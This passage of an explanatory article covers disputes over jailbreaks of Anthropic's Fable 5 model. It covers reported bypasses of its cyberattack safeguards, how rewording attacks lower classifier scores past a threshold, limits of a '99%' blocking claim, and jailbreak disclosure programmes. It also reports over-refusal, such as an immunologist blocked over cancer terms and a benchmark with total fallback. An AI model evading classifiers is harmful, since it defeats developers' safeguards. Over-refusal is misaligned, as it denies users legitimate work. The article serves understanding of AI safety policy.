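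The exploit demonstration is also harder to dismiss than the rest. Anthropic called the behaviour in the report routine defensive work, yet its later list of what its classifiers should stop included exploit development among the high-risk activities. A demonstration that helps to test a repair may be far from a usable weapon, but a classifier designed to stop such weapons might reasonably have stopped the demonstration too.

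Separately, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said on social media that Fable 5 had given useful information on several forbidden subjects, and posted screenshots. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the posts did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. Screenshots rarely show whether an answer is correct or gives an attacker anything that other sources don't, so they can't settle the dispute. Other commentators accepted that someone had broken the safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) stated that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

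### How the safety margin works

Anthropic's case also depends on where it had set the classifier's boundary. The company blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request must be heavily disguised to get through. It calls these probably harmless requests a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Suppose a classifier gives dangerous requests scores of at least 0.8, and a certain rewording lowers any score by 0.15. With a threshold of 0.7, a dangerous request that scores 0.8 falls to 0.65 and gets through. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier still blocks it. The lower threshold also blocks a harmless request that scores 0.55, and the rewording gets that request through at 0.40. The user has then bypassed the classifier, but only for a harmless request that the developer blocked as a precaution.

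Anthropic places all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in this minor category. Its explanation is plausible, but a margin protects only if the classifier gives dangerous requests high scores and the attack lowers those scores by less than the margin's width. An attack that makes a dangerous request look like a cooking question would cross any margin that users could tolerate.

### What "over 99%" covers

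Anthropic trained the new classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report, and says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, according to the company, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

The announcement doesn't say how many attempts the figure covers or how much they differed. Testers would need about 300 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident of a rate above 99%. Even with a much larger sample, the figure would describe only one technique. Anthropic built the classifier with that technique in mind, so the test probably resembled the tuning data. Like the example defence's guard model, the new classifier could do much worse on unfamiliar attacks.

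Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is some evidence that the defence also resists attacks other than the Amazon technique. But Anthropic gives no success rate for new variants, and the public knows CAISI's opinion only from Anthropic, whose product it tested.

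### What the wider block cost users

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but its announcement doesn't say by how much. Users had complained about false alarms before the change. ilSoftware.it mentions an immunologist who triggered the safeguards with standard cancer terminology.

The launch figure of under 5% of sessions is an average, and some users fared much worse. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes independent testers who could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. It reports a 100% fallback rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench. A fallback is better for the user than a refusal because they still get an answer, but someone who needs the stronger model for security work may rarely reach it. Fallbacks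 also complicate jailbreak tests because testers have to record which model produced each answer.

In *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that the wider block hurts defenders more than attackers. Defenders write and debug code every day, and most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, while attackers can use foreign or open-weight models. Her argument is strongest for work that those models do equally well. If Mythos 5 can find flaws that no other model can, as Anthropic claims, blocking that work withholds something from attackers.

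A developer can update a classifier after release so that it blocks fewer harmless requests. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* reports that Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, took advice from experts and updated the training data. The new version blocks 85% fewer harmless queries than the original. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an older model, which is now Opus 5. The 85% figure doesn't show whether the new version also lets more attacks through, so a loosened layer needs retesting as much as a tightened one.

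### Whether a government can demand no jailbreaks

Nolan reports a demand to fix one jailbreak or withdraw the models. After the suspension, the government went further and, according to The Straits Times, sought assurances that nobody could use the models to harm the United States. Taken literally, this would require a defence that no harmful jailbreak could get past.

Anthropic replied that perfect resistance does not appear possible for any developer today. It argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model available to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but its claim about perfect resistance is supported by Vassilev's proof about guardrails and by the UK AI Security Institute's success against every system it had tested. Even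 if a developer achieved perfect resistance, no test could confirm it.

Moussouris had a different objection, arguing that developers could not meaningfully fix this behaviour because any attempt would make the model worse at repairing software. The new classifier suggests that Anthropic could block the reported technique after all, but that doing so made the model less useful for repairing software, as she had predicted.

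The government's position is more reasonable if it was only asking Anthropic to act on a known weakness, since a developer can do that and outsiders can check the result. Ninety minutes is very little time to train and test a classifier, but it might be enough to send all requests about hacking to an older model. Senator Mark Warner accepted that some export restrictions on AI models may be warranted, but told CyberScoop that such decisions need clear rules and a transparent process based on risk.

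The government lifted its export controls on Anthropic without a guarantee that the company's models could not be jailbroken. That day, Anthropic wrote that it still expected people to find jailbreaks. In *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*, Gold (2026) reports that Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Gold adds that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

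Anthropic has since proposed that developers should respond faster to more severe jailbreaks. For the most severe class, it promises to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. A standard for response speed is more practical than requiring that no jailbreaks exist, but it works only if people report the jailbreaks they find.

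### Reporting a jailbreak

Publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has repaired the defence would let attackers use it. Security researchers have long dealt with the same problem in ordinary software through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to the maker and waits, often for a few months, before publishing. Since 1988 a centre called CERT/CC has passed such reports to the affected companies and arranged when to make them public.

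Jailbreaks have no equivalent reporting system. AI Frontiers found that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report one. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company judges their findings by criteria they cannot see. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says it does so because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on feedback buttons in its products, which give researchers no way to explain a method.

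Rich Barton-Cooper, who wrote the article with Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, tried to report a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025. He emailed screenshots that included instructions for a chemical weapon, with the dangerous details removed, and received only an automated reply. The article suggests that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from answering, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both look for jailbreaks and would benefit from better reporting channels, but the companies' published rules support much of what they say.

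Confidentiality rules can keep a jailbreak private long after it has been fixed. Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose even resolved ones without its consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings. It is also unclear under these agreements whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Some researchers avoid the programmes for this reason and publish on social media instead.

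Anthropic's newer programme for reporting hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. But the programme doesn't pay for reports or cover weapons. AI Frontiers attributes the programme's openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the suspension.

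### What stays out of public view

Private reporting makes it hard to judge how often a defence has failed. A company can announce that thousands of hours of testing found no universal jailbreak, while the people who found narrower ones may not be free to describe them. If the public knows of only two failures, those may be the only ones, or there may be many more that confidentiality agreements keep secret. The public failures aren't a fair sample either, because they tend to come from people who want attention or from incidents too large to hide.

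The Fable 5 dispute shows how little information outsiders may have. In June, a reporter said in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that few specifics of Amazon's finding were public. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. CAISI's opinion of the safeguards might have helped, but the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* mentions reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

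AI Frontiers proposes an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them by one standard, warn every affected company and let researchers publish after a limited delay. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool depends on companies choosing to take part.

Developers can publish more without waiting for a clearing house. For each jailbreak, the developers of the example defence could give the date of the report, the subject, the severity and the number of days until the repair, along with the four rows of their retest table. These details wouldn't reveal to an attacker how the jailbreak worked.
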